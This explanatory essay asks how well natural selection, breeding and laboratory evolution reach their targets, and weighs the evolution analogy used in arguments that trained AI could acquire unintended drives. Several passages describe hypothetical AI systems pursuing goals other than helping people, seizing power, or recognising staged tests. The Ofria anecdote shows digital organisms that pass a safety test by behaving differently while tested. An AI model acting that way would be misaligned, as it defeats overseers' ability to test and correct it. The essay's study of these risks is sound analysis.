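Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and brains over more than three billion years, but unlike bridge or rocket design, it has no intended goal against which to check the results. Although it can't show how often a score captures what somebody intended, it can show how closely a very long search approaches the thing it scores, and what happens to the products when conditions change. This assumes that selection scores a single thing, which biologists and philosophers dispute.

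### Whether selection has an objective

The usual candidate for what natural selection optimises is inclusive fitness, which the biologist William Hamilton introduced in 1964. An organism's inclusive fitness counts the offspring it produces by its own efforts, plus the extra offspring it helps relatives produce, weighted by how closely related they are. A full sibling's extra offspring count for half. A gene that makes an animal give up one offspring can therefore spread if the sacrifice lets a full sibling raise more than two extra.

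Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, argued mathematically that natural selection tends to produce organisms that act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. In his model, gene frequencies always change in the direction of higher inclusive fitness, and once no feasible mutation can spread, every individual is doing as well as its options allow. The proof makes two assumptions that Grafen calls important limitations, namely that the effects of social behaviour on offspring numbers simply add up, and that the value of a behaviour doesn't depend on how common it is.

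In *Fitness maximization*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that "selection maximises fitness" can mean four things. The claim can be about a population's average fitness or each individual's fitness, and about where evolution stops or which way it moves. None of the four versions implies any of the others, and there are problems with all of them.

Natural selection can make a population's average fitness as high as possible while leaving most individuals without the best combination of genes, as sickle-cell anaemia shows. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause the disease. Suppose that people with no copy have 90% of the fitness of people with one, and that people with two copies have 10% (invented figures). Selection then holds the variant at 10% of all gene copies, the frequency that maximises average fitness. At that frequency, only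 18% of people have the best combination, while 81% lack protection and 1% have anaemia. The whole population can't have exactly one copy, because a quarter of the children of two such parents inherit two.

A new mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia could break this deadlock. Birch accepts that, given enough time, such mutations may bring organisms close to their best available form. Whether they arrive before the environment changes is an empirical question that cannot be answered with a theorem.

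Average fitness can also fall when selection is the only force at work. For example, when trees compete for light, a taller tree gains light at its neighbours' expense, so height spreads, and the forest ends up growing much more wood to collect the same sunlight. This is compatible with Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930, which proves that a certain rate of change in average fitness is never negative. As Birch explains, that rate is calculated as if the effect of each gene variant stayed fixed, whereas selection keeps changing those effects by changing which other genes are common.

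Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, also object that Grafen's theorems would hold even if genetic obstacles like the sickle-cell one were everywhere and most organisms were poorly designed. The theorems therefore can't justify expecting good design. If biologists are right to expect it, that is because predictions based on it keep succeeding.

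Selection can also favour different outcomes for different genes in one body. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues that we can treat an organism as an agent pursuing fitness only if its traits evolved to serve one overall end. In the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, one variant of the X chromosome destroys sperm that carry a Y. This leaves the male with far fewer viable sperm, but the variant spreads because all the remaining sperm carry it. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, allowing the parasite to complete its life cycle. Okasha thinks organisms suppress most such internal conflicts. If so, inclusive fitness is a fair approximation to an objective for whole organisms.

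### Sex ratios in fig wasps

In 1967, Hamilton derived one of the best-known numerical predictions in evolutionary biology, for the share of her eggs that a mother should make sons. It applies to many fig wasps, in which one or more mothers crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and die. Their offspring mate inside the fig. The sons then die there, while the fertilised daughters fly off to find new figs.

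Suppose n mothers lay equally many eggs. All but one of them make a fraction r of their eggs sons, and the remaining mother makes a fraction x. Her success is the number of daughters she sends out plus the number of daughters, her own or other mothers', that her sons fertilise. Per egg laid, this is

W = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)r)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)].

The first term is her own daughters. The first square bracket is her sons' share of all the males in the fig, and the second is the supply of females. Evolution stops when no mother can gain by departing from what the others do. To find that point, differentiate W with respect to x, set x equal to r, and set the result to zero:

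−1 − 1/n + (n − 1)(1 − r)/(nr) = 0.

Multiplying by nr and rearranging gives (n − 1)(1 − r) = (n + 1)r, so r = (n − 1)/2n.

A mother alone in a fig gains nothing from extra sons, because they only compete with their brothers. The formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. As more mothers share the fig, her sons increasingly compete with other mothers' sons, and the best share of sons rises towards half. The formula needs a correction for wasps, because their sons develop from unfertilised eggs, and inbreeding then makes mothers more closely related to daughters than to sons. The corrected share for n mothers is (n − 1)(2n − 1)/[n(4n − 1)].

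| Mothers in the fig | Predicted share of sons | With the correction for wasps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |

In the 1980s the biologist Edward Allen Herre counted the sons and daughters of fig wasps in Panama. When a mother was alone in a fig, few of her offspring were sons, and the share of sons rose with the number of mothers, much as the theory predicts, though not exactly. Among the 13 species he compared, those that regularly encounter varying numbers of mothers adjust their sex ratios more than those whose mothers are usually alone. So the wasps do best in situations where selection has often acted on them.

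Raja and colleagues discovered in 2008 how the fig wasp *Liporrhopalum tentacularis* adjusts its sex ratio to the number of rival mothers. Each mother lays mostly sons at first and then mostly daughters. When several mothers crowd into a fig, each runs out of room sooner, so sons make up a larger share of her eggs. She doesn't respond to the number of rivals itself, so the adjustment doesn't happen when several mothers share a fig with plenty of room. Selection reached a precise target here through a crude rule, which works because figs with more mothers are usually more crowded.

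The wasps also illustrate Birch's distinction between individual and average fitness. Suppose two mothers lay 100 eggs each. At 25% sons, each sends out 75 daughters. If both cut their sons to 10%, each would send out 90, but either could then do better by laying more sons to fertilise the other's daughters. The predicted 25% is therefore each mother's best response to the other, but it leaves both worse off than if both laid fewer sons. Grafen's 2006 proof doesn't cover this case, because the best ratio depends on how common other ratios are.

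### One code in a million

The genetic code is the set of rules by which cells translate DNA into proteins. DNA has 64 three-letter words, most of which stand for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. If a cell misreads one letter, it may insert the wrong amino acid, which tends to do less damage if it is chemically similar to the right one.

In 1998, Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst tested how well the genetic code limits the damage from one-letter errors. They generated a million random codes by keeping the natural grouping of three-letter words but shuffling which amino acid went with which group. They scored each code by how much, on average, a one-letter error changed the amino acid's affinity for water, giving more weight to the errors that cells make most often. Only one of the million codes scored better than the natural one.

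That is about 20 bits of optimisation on the measure of narrowness used for search problems. The natural code is still far from the best possible. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to shuffle the amino acids, so if one code in a million is better, more than two trillion better codes exist. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single hit in a million trials, but the true number must be enormous. Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin concluded in 2007 that the natural code lies about halfway up the nearest peak. A likely reason it stopped there is that once thousands of proteins depended on the code, almost any change would have damaged many of them at once.

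The comparison doesn't prove that selection against errors produced the genetic code. Similar amino acids may have similar codons partly because the early code grew by splitting existing groups of codons between related amino acids. The wasps are better evidence of what selection can do, since Hamilton's formula predicts how their behaviour should change from one fig to the next.

### Where selection stops short

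The left recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls muscles of the voice box, runs down the neck into the chest, loops under the aorta and climbs back up. In a giraffe this detour adds several metres. In our fishlike ancestors the corresponding nerve ran directly to the gills, passing behind a blood vessel. As necks grew longer and the heart moved down into the chest, the vessel dragged the nerve with it. Each small lengthening did little harm, whereas a direct route would require the nerve to grow on the other side of an artery in the embryo. A few people do have a direct nerve on the right side, because an artery there developed unusually, and it works well. Selection moves by small steps from what already exists, so it can get stuck on one design even when a better one is possible.

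Some traits are by-products of other traits, so they are neither successes nor failures of natural selection. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued in 1979 that biologists were too ready to invent a purpose for every feature. They compared many features to the tapering spaces beneath the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Artists filled those spaces with mosaics, but the spaces are there because any dome resting on round arches leaves them. The human chin may be a similar by-product, formed by the way two parts of the jaw grow. Counting such traits as successes would exaggerate how much selection achieves.

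Selection can also be too weak to finish a job. In a finite population, luck affects which variants spread, and a tiny advantage gets lost in the noise. For a variant with a small advantage s in a population of effective size N, the chance of spreading to everyone is about

4Ns / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

times the chance for a mutation with no effect. Geneticists often put the long-term effective size of the human population at about 10,000. At that size, a mutation that raises fitness by one part in a thousand is about 40 times as likely to spread as a neutral one. A mutation that raises it by one part in a million is only 2% likelier to spread than a neutral one, and an equally harmful mutation is only 2% less likely. Since harmful mutations are much more common than helpful ones, the trait stops improving.

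The geneticist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier and uses it to explain mutation rates. Humans make roughly one copying error per 100 million DNA letters per generation, about fifty times the rate of the bacterium *E. coli*, whose populations are vastly larger. Part of the difference arises because a human generation involves many more cell divisions. Still, the pattern fits Lynch's explanation, in which each further improvement in copying brings a smaller benefit, until selection in a small population can no longer favour it.

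The nerve and the drift barrier leave organisms less fit than they might have been, but they don't make organisms pursue a different goal. The argument about AI draws on another kind of failure, in which a capable creature pursues something other than fitness.

### Sucralose, contraception and AI

Human ancestors who enjoyed sweetness ate more ripe fruit, and those who enjoyed sex had more children. Selection therefore left people with a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, but not with a wish to maximise their inclusive fitness, an idea few people had heard of before the twentieth century. Once people had the technology, they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy, and contraceptives, which allow sex without offspring.

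Yudkowsky and Soares present this history in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a conversation between two aliens watching early humans. According to *IABIED Book Review*, which sets out the book's case and its critics', one alien expects humans to care only about fitness, because selection rewards nothing else. The other expects humans to have various drives that merely went along with fitness, and to keep those drives after they learn what fitness is. The second alien turns out to be right. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) adds that the book illustrates the role of chance with the peacock's tail, which nobody who knew only the rules of natural selection would have predicted.

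The inference from humans to AI then runs roughly as follows:

1. Selection scored human ancestors only on reproduction, and it produced drives that accompanied reproduction in the conditions of the time.
2. When people gained new options, the ones that best satisfied those drives often did nothing for reproduction.
3. AI training also scores only outward behaviour, so it too can produce drives that merely accompany a high score.
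4. A much more capable AI will have options that it never had in training, and some of them will satisfy its drives better than helping people does.
5. Developers can't work out in advance what those drives are or what would satisfy them best.
6. Very few of the things such an AI might want involve people flourishing, so the result would probably be disastrous.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the later steps with Mink, a fictional chatbot that its makers train to delight users and keep them subscribed. Once Mink was powerful, it might prefer a "zero calorie" version of a delighted user, such as conversations made of meaningless strings of text with no real person taking part. Training never ruled this out because no user ever typed such strings, just as our ancestors never came across sucralose.

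The last step repeats the argument from rare goals and needs the same support. The case of humans is relevant mainly to the third and fourth steps, and critics deny that it is very relevant even to those.

### What counts as the objective

In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critic who partly agrees with the argument's conclusion objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals. The essay also shows how to fix the argument, by treating fitness as the counterpart of the loss in machine learning and asking whether humans want to minimise that loss. They don't, so the argument still holds, but it now concerns only the link between an objective and the drives it produces. Evolution has no bearing on the separate worry about whether developers have written down the right objective.

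Another difficulty is that one can describe the objective in several ways. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the optimist remarks that one could say a dairy farmer is "really" breeding cows for fitness, since the best milkers get to reproduce. But we would normally say the farmer is breeding them for milk. If we describe natural selection in the same way, it favoured humans who hunted, mated, found allies and avoided disease, and people do want to do those things. This description is reasonable, but anyone who chooses it after seeing what people want is bound to find that selection succeeded.

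*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also disputes that people have missed the target by much. It argues that most people want there to be future people like themselves, and that our supposedly misdirected interests led to industry and a population explosion. But population growth is weak evidence that people are close to the target, because a variant spreads by leaving more copies than its rivals, whether the species grows or shrinks. It seems fairer to say, as one reader of the essay did, that people have far more children than chance would produce and far fewer than they could.

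Natural selection has had little time to respond to the contraceptive pill, which went on sale in 1960, two or three generations ago. If the desire to have children is partly heritable, it will become more common, because people who feel it strongly will leave more descendants. This would correct part of the mismatch, but only over many generations, whereas developers can retrain a network in weeks.

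### Genes, brains and weights

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that evolution and gradient descent change different things. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. They compare evolution to training a program that in turn trains a network. It would be no surprise if that network had odd behaviours that nobody could predict from the program's objective, but this would be weak evidence about what happens when a network is trained directly.

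Rough figures support them. The human genome has about 3.2 billion letters, which can hold 6.4 billion bits at two bits per letter. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections. Even at one bit per connection, a full description of the brain would take over 15,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that genes could hardly specify a wish as abstract as "maximise inclusive fitness" in every adult brain, regardless of upbringing. On that view, selection's failure to produce such a wish is very weak evidence about methods that act directly on the network.

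Natural selection also provides less feedback than AI training, since it depends on little more than how many descendants an animal leaves. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* points out that developers can supply billions of examples of the outputs they want, which leaves much less room for strange drives.

Barnett and colleagues think the way people learn during their lives is a closer parallel to training than natural selection is. If a child grows up in a culture where everyone regards lending at interest as wrong, the adult will very probably regard it as wrong too. But this example supports their case less than it seems to, because children have evolved dispositions to imitate, seek approval and absorb the norms around them, which already suit them to learning from a culture. A network has such dispositions only if its training produces them.

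*IABIED Book Review* partly defends the comparison between AI training and evolution. Fitting a reward model to human feedback and then using it to train a chatbot resembles evolution shaping the brain's reward system, which then guides learning. The resemblance is limited because training the chatbot still adjusts its weights directly, and developers can inspect or replace the reward model between runs.

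The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that human evolution is the only known case of an outer search producing a general intelligence, and that none of its differences from AI training affects the lesson he draws from it. Being the only known case makes evolution worth studying, but doesn't show that it is typical. Dense feedback doesn't fully answer him, though, because developers can supply examples only for situations they can create, and he is worried about an AI that has options nobody could offer it in training.

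### Watching and revising

In his review of the book, MacAskill makes what may be the most practical objection, which is that AI developers will be trying to build systems that pursue their intended goals even in unfamiliar situations, whereas evolution had no such aim for fitness. Developers can observe a system in many situations, including ones they design to provoke bad behaviour. They can also shape individual systems in fine detail, partly examine what goes on inside them, and train against a general desire for power, which natural selection tended to favour.

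One defender of the book replied that MacAskill misstates the argument. On this reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution only to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated, even within a single training run. Their pessimism depends on further claims that some complications are hard to spot, some are hard to fix, and some appear only after an AI has reflected on its own goals or built new AIs. MacAskill's list concerns the whole process of development, in which people look at results and make changes, so it addresses neither the claim about a single run nor the complications that appear late.

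Another reader objected that the book never distinguishes a single run from the whole process this carefully. If the argument concerns only the single run, the book needs to explain what happens when developers examine the results and adjust. The defender thought this omission acceptable in a book for the general public.

The defender seems right that evolution was never meant to be the whole argument, but this also means the comparison contributes less. If everything depends on whether developers can find and fix bad drives in time, the relevant evidence is how well their methods do this. Evolution provides no such evidence, because nobody was checking for bad drives as it happened.

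Another defence of the comparison with evolution is that humans went from a world they could barely alter to one they can remake, so it was predictable that they would find better ways to satisfy their drives. An AI that gained real power would make the same transition. Developers can't rehearse this properly, because a sufficiently clever AI might not believe that a staged opportunity to seize power was real. This transition is the strongest reason to prefer evolution to selective breeding as a comparison, since a farmer's animals never acquire such power. It gives a reason to worry about how an AI would behave with real power, which remains untested, but it doesn't establish what the AI would do.

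### Whether the mismatch was predictable

Yudkowsky and Soares stress how hard it would have been to foresee sucralose. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* doubts this, arguing that aliens studying early humans could have predicted that a technological civilisation would care about sex, sugar and fun if they had looked at human drives instead of reasoning from the objective. The pessimist replies that competent aliens could make similar predictions about chatbots, and that these wouldn't be reassuring. Both can be right. Sweetness without calories is an obvious possibility once it is known that people like sweetness for its own sake, so predicting an AI's behaviour depends heavily on how well developers can discover what it has learned to pursue.

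*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* raises a separate objection, that the argument proves too much. Human descendants will also change unpredictably through selection and culture, so by the same reasoning they too should end up with worthless lives and kill anyone weaker than themselves. A reply in the comments compares values to an engine. Random changes to the blueprint will nearly always ruin it, but changes made by competent people who want it to work need not. On this account, good things survive because those who value them deliberately pass them on. That answers the objection for descendants raised by careful parents, but it would apply equally to an AI whose makers knew what they were doing, so the dispute still depends on what developers can do.

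### How much one species can show

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares using evolution today as evidence about trained minds to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all wars. The average is a sensible guide before the war begins, but relying on it is absurd once there are reports from the front. In 2005 an analogy with evolution may have been among the best evidence available, but researchers can now train real systems, change the conditions and see which goal each one pursues.

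Barnett and colleagues find the evidence from real systems reassuring. They say that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, and that its developers have made it more controllable by releasing it, observing problems and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a co-worker who brings in home-made biscuits. That comparison assumes a lot, since we know from long experience why people usually bake. Barnett and colleagues were also describing the AI systems of November 2025, and we would need newer evidence to know whether their description still fits.

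Even critics of the argument from evolution accept a weak version of it. Humans prove that a search can produce a capable agent whose wants differ from what the search selected for, and that the gap can stay small until the agent gains new options.

The human examples do not establish how often drives stop serving the ends for which selection favoured them. Humans are one species, and writers on AI chose sugar and sex as examples because those drives had failed in this way. Thirst, fear of heights and love of one's children came from the same process and still mostly serve their original ends. Nobody has a list of human drives from which to calculate the share that fail, and that share would also depend on how far conditions had changed. Estimating a rate for trained systems would require many searches with known objectives and deliberate changes of conditions, whereas natural selection has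 run only once on Earth, without records.

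## Breeding and laboratory evolution toward a chosen goal

Breeders and laboratory scientists choose a goal in advance, whereas natural selection has none. They also keep records, and some have repeated a search often enough to see which results recur.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the result of one round of selection with a short formula, which Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives as

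response = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, and the response is how far their offspring exceed it. Heritability is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on. The rest comes from things like feed, luck and gene combinations that break up in the next generation.

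Suppose a flock of chickens has an average weight of 2,000 grams and a standard deviation of 200 grams. The breeder keeps the heaviest 5%, which average about 400 grams more than the flock. Hill puts the heritability of body weight in chickens at about 0.25, so the offspring should keep only a quarter of that advantage and average 2,100 grams. This is the earlier calculation for a proxy with normal errors. A bird's weight is a proxy for the genes it will pass on, and heritability is k.

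Selection also changes traits that the breeder ignores, because many genes affect several traits at once. Geneticists call this correlated response. If selection changes the chosen trait by R, it changes a second trait by

r × (σ₂/σ₁) × R,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the genetic effects on the first and second traits, and r is the correlation between those effects. In the flock, σ₁ is 100 grams, because heritability is a ratio of variances and 100²/200² = 0.25. Suppose that leg strength, on a 100-point scale, has a σ₂ of 4 points and that r is −0.3 (invented figures). Each generation then adds 100 grams of weight and takes away 1.2 points of leg strength. If these numbers hold for ten generations, the birds end up a kilogram heavier and 12 points weaker in the leg. A breeder who only weighs them will see steady success.

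Strictly, the equation predicts only the first generation, because selection changes which genes are common. Breeders usually extend it to later generations by assuming that infinitely many genes each have a tiny effect. Hill calls that assumption biologically unrealistic but says it works well enough that many practitioners don't worry much about it.

### A century of selection in maize

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein content of its kernels. According to *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007), Hopkins started four strains from a single variety, Burr's White, and selected one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. He and his successors analysed individual ears in each generation and took seed from about one in five.

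| Strain | At the start | After 10 generations | After about 100 generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High oil | 4.7% | 7.4% | 22.4% |
| Low oil | 4.7% | 2.7% | About 1% |
| High protein | 10.9% | 14.3% | 26.9% |
| Low protein | 10.9% | 8.6% | About 4% |

Most of the early figures come from Smith (1908), *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding*. The final figures for the high strains come from field trials that Dudley reports. Those for the low strains come from *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, which also puts the high strains at 20% oil and 32% protein. On either set of figures, all four strains moved a long way in the intended direction. The low strains stopped changing after generation 76, when one of them had almost no oil left to remove. The high strains were still improving after 100 generations.

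This was much more progress than a geneticist would ordinarily predict from the variation in the original field, probably because very many genes affect each trait. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil between the high and low strains, and that none accounted for more than 2% of it. Dudley estimates that variants favouring oil made up only about 20% of the gene copies in Burr's White.

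Suppose that exactly 50 genes affect oil content, all equally. Each plant has 100 copies of these genes, and on average 20 of the copies raise oil content, with a standard deviation of 4. A plant with all 100 favourable copies would be 20 standard deviations above the average, and any given plant in the original field had about a one in 10⁷⁰ chance of being like that. Selection can still approach such a plant by repeatedly crossing plants that have a few more favourable copies than their neighbours, much as the weasel program approached its phrase.

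The rest of the kernel changed too. Between generations 67 and 99, protein in the high-protein strain rose from 22.8% to 26.9%, while starch fell from 32.7% to 23.4%. A kernel with more protein has less room for everything else, but starch fell by more than twice as much as protein rose. When geneticists crossed the high- and low-protein strains, 40 of the 50 genomic regions that affected protein also affected starch. Other changes are harder to trace to the selected trait. Over the first 70 generations, protein rose from 10.9% to about 15% in both the high-oil and the low-oil strain, so oil content alone can't have caused the rise.

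After 48 generations, the breeders reversed the direction of selection in a branch of each strain. All four branches eventually responded, so the strains still had enough variation to change in the opposite direction after half a century of selection.

In a more recent maize project, plant breeders tried to make an inserted foreign gene more active by selecting plants in which its activity was high. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels* reports that they were also selecting for one of the plant's own genes, which had the same promoter (the stretch of DNA that helps control how active a gene is).

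### Side effects in farm animals

Breeders have selected meat chickens more intensively than any other livestock. In one trial that Hill describes, eight-week-old birds from a line preserved since 1957 weighed 0.81 kilograms, while commercial birds of 2001 weighed 3.95 kilograms on the same diet. Comparisons of old and new diets showed that at least 80% of the gain in weight was genetic.

By 1991, commercial carcasses also had 5.9 percentage points more fat than those of the 1957 line. Breeders selected against fat, and by 2001 the difference had shrunk to 5.3 points, although the birds had continued to get heavier. Leg strength and survival in poultry similarly worsened under intensive selection for production, then improved in meat chickens once breeders selected for them too. A genetic correlation makes two goals harder to combine, but breeders can usually find some birds that do well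 on both.

According to *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective*, a 1998 review by Rauw and colleagues concluded from cases like these that animals from populations bred for high production efficiency seem to be at greater risk of behavioural, physiological and immunological problems. The proposed reason is that an animal has limited resources, so selection can commit more of them to growth or milk and leave less for whatever the breeding goal omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model similarly has attributes that compete for a shared budget.

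There is plenty of evidence of such harm. A meta-analysis cited in the same article found that selecting poultry for faster growth had a large negative effect on immune function. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* reports that pigs bred for lean growth are more fearful and more prone to a stress syndrome, and that their meat is often poor as a result. *Research in Reproduction* reports that about 60% of pregnancy attempts in dairy cattle fail, and attributes this partly to high milk yield. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock*, attribute the neglect of fertility, welfare and health to past breeding goals that focused on growth.

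Reviews of side effects can't show how often selection leaves other traits unchanged, because their authors look for harm. *Reproductive robustness differs between generalist and specialist maternal rabbit lines* argues that selection for high production doesn't necessarily damage other traits, and cites studies of dairy cows and rabbits in which it did not. Some side effects are welcome, as in an experiment described in *A Hypothesis and Review*, where selecting young poultry for body weight made them less aggressive.

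### Selecting cages instead of hens

A hen in a shared cage can lay more eggs than her cage-mates because she is healthier or because she bullies them. A breeder can't tell which from each hen's egg count. Suppose an aggressive hen lays 20 extra eggs a year but causes each of her eight cage-mates to lay 5 fewer (again invented figures). She has the best record in the cage, but the cage produces 20 fewer eggs a year because of her. A study cited in *A Hypothesis and Review* reported that selection for egg production has produced hens that are more dominant and aggressive than unselected ones.

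*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a breeding programme that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed the daughters of each cockerel together and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed. Annual mortality in these shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* adds that each cage held nine birds and that the final mortality was similar to that of unselected hens living alone.

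Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes the experiment as a comparison of two methods, breeding from the best hen in each cage and breeding from the best cages. The only comparison in Muir's summary is with an unselected control line kept in single-bird cages. It shows that the selected hens eventually survived together about as well as ordinary hens survive apart. It doesn't show what selecting individual layers would have done, and without unselected hens in shared cages, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from breeding rather than from better husbandry.

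*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes experiments with flour beetles and the small plant *Arabidopsis*. Selecting whole groups changed the beetles' population size and the plants' leaf area, while selecting individuals changed neither. Selecting groups can therefore reach a goal that selecting individuals misses, because a group's measured trait includes its members' effects on each other.

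### Proteins and enzymes

Biochemists can test far more candidates than any breeder. There are 20⁸⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴, possible protein chains of 80 amino acids, since each amino acid can be any of 20 kinds. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched a large random sample of these chains for proteins that bind ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. They exposed the whole pool to ATP, washed away whatever didn't stick, copied what remained and repeated the process.

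Keefe and Szostak estimated that roughly one random chain in 10¹¹ binds ATP, though *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* gives their result as one in 10¹². These figures make the target 37 to 40 bits narrow. Starting pools can be as large as 10¹³ sequences, according to *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*. A pool that size would contain 10 to 100 binders. The weasel program needed credit for partial success to find its phrase, but a search like Keefe and Szostak's can find its first binders by chance because it tests trillions of candidates at once and reliably separates the few that work.

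Binding is a fairly easy task for a protein. A true enzyme has to hold another molecule in a precise position and change it chemically, and *A methodology for calculating the rarity* argues that no random pool has ever yielded a sequence for a job that demanding. Researchers can improve the odds by starting from something better than random chains. *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase from a library* reports an enzyme found among newly designed proteins, so design had narrowed the search before selection began.

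In directed evolution, chemists start with a working enzyme, make many mutated versions of its gene, test the resulting proteins, and repeat the process with the best. Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, is known for the rule that you get what you screen for. In the first demonstration in 1993, she and Keqin Chen wanted the protein-cutting enzyme subtilisin E to work in an organic solvent. *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation* reports that they succeeded after testing only about 4,000 variants. Most of the helpful mutations were in loops on the enzyme's surface, away from the cutting site, and their effects weren't additive. Chen and Arnold didn't need to predict any of this, because they tested for the property they wanted.

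A screen can select for traits other than the intended one. Some early screens grew bacteria on a plate and looked for the clear halo that forms around a colony when its enzyme breaks down the surrounding material. A colony can have a wide halo because its enzyme is better or because it makes more of an ordinary enzyme, and the screen selects both. Selecting for survival has the same problem. In 2019, Knopp and colleagues found that about one in 10⁸ random chains of 50 amino acids made bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. These chains lodged in the cell membrane and kept the drug out, so the bacteria survived even though the chains did nothing to the drug itself.

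### Twelve populations of bacteria

Repeating a search from the same starting point shows which results it reaches reliably. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes the routine. Each day, staff move 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can revive the ancestors and make them compete with their descendants.

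Lenski chose the conditions but did not select for a trait, so the only measure of success is how well the bacteria compete in those flasks. They have kept improving by that measure. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that a curve with no upper limit fits 50,000 generations of data better than one that levels off, although the gains keep slowing.

The medium also contains citrate, which the ancestral strain couldn't use as food in those conditions. After 15 years, cells in one population evolved the ability to use it and soon dominated their flask. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that this was still the only one of the twelve populations to have done so after 30 years. Someone who had set up a single flask to get citrate users would probably not have got them, even though the bacteria in it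 would have become fitter.

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), Minnich and Hovde dispute the idea that citrate use depends on rare historical accidents. In earlier experiments with Dustin Van Hofwegen, they selected for citrate use directly and obtained it much faster than Lenski's experiment did. Its rarity may therefore reflect Lenski's conditions, which gave little reward for the first steps towards using citrate, more than the limits of what *E. coli* can evolve.

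Even the dependable gains are narrower than they sound. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved bacteria outcompete their ancestors when the two share a flask, but produce fewer cells than the ancestors when each grows alone. The evolved cells are larger, but the experiment would not have met a goal of producing more of them.

### Exploits in digital evolution

Selection inside a computer can go wrong in another way, because the score depends on the program that calculates it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs, simulated creatures and designs, much as Dawkins bred strings of letters.

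In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the braking pressure on the cable that aircraft hook when they land on a carrier. A good score required low stress on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously fast. They applied so much force that the value was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

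Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots to travel across a floor. Their simulator used larger time steps for bodies with few cells to save computing time. Evolution produced tiny bodies whose lowest cells sank into the floor between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells upwards, and the energy this added sent the robots vibrating quickly across the ground. The researchers stopped this by raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator handled time and contact with the ground.

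Charles Ofria's case is closer to a failed safety test. He wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the surviving organisms had code that stopped them copying when they received those inputs. Ofria changed the test inputs to match those of the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck and copied quickly afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and removing any organism that was faster than its ancestors. Deleting organisms that failed the test was enough to produce ones that behaved differently during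 it, with no intention to deceive.

These cases prove that such exploits happen but don't show how often. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the runs that went as planned. In many of the stories, the researchers closed the loophole and then got the behaviour they wanted, though one group of physicists gave up after a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms broke their model a second time.

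In a simulation, a high score can be false even for the trait being measured. Feldt's software scored perfectly for low stress while applying a force that would have destroyed the aircraft. Breeders rarely have this problem. The Illinois breeders measured the oil in real kernels, so a high score meant that the oil was there. Selection on such measurements has dependably changed the measured trait as long as there was heritable variation. The unwelcome surprises have come from traits that nobody was measuring, such as problems with chickens' legs.

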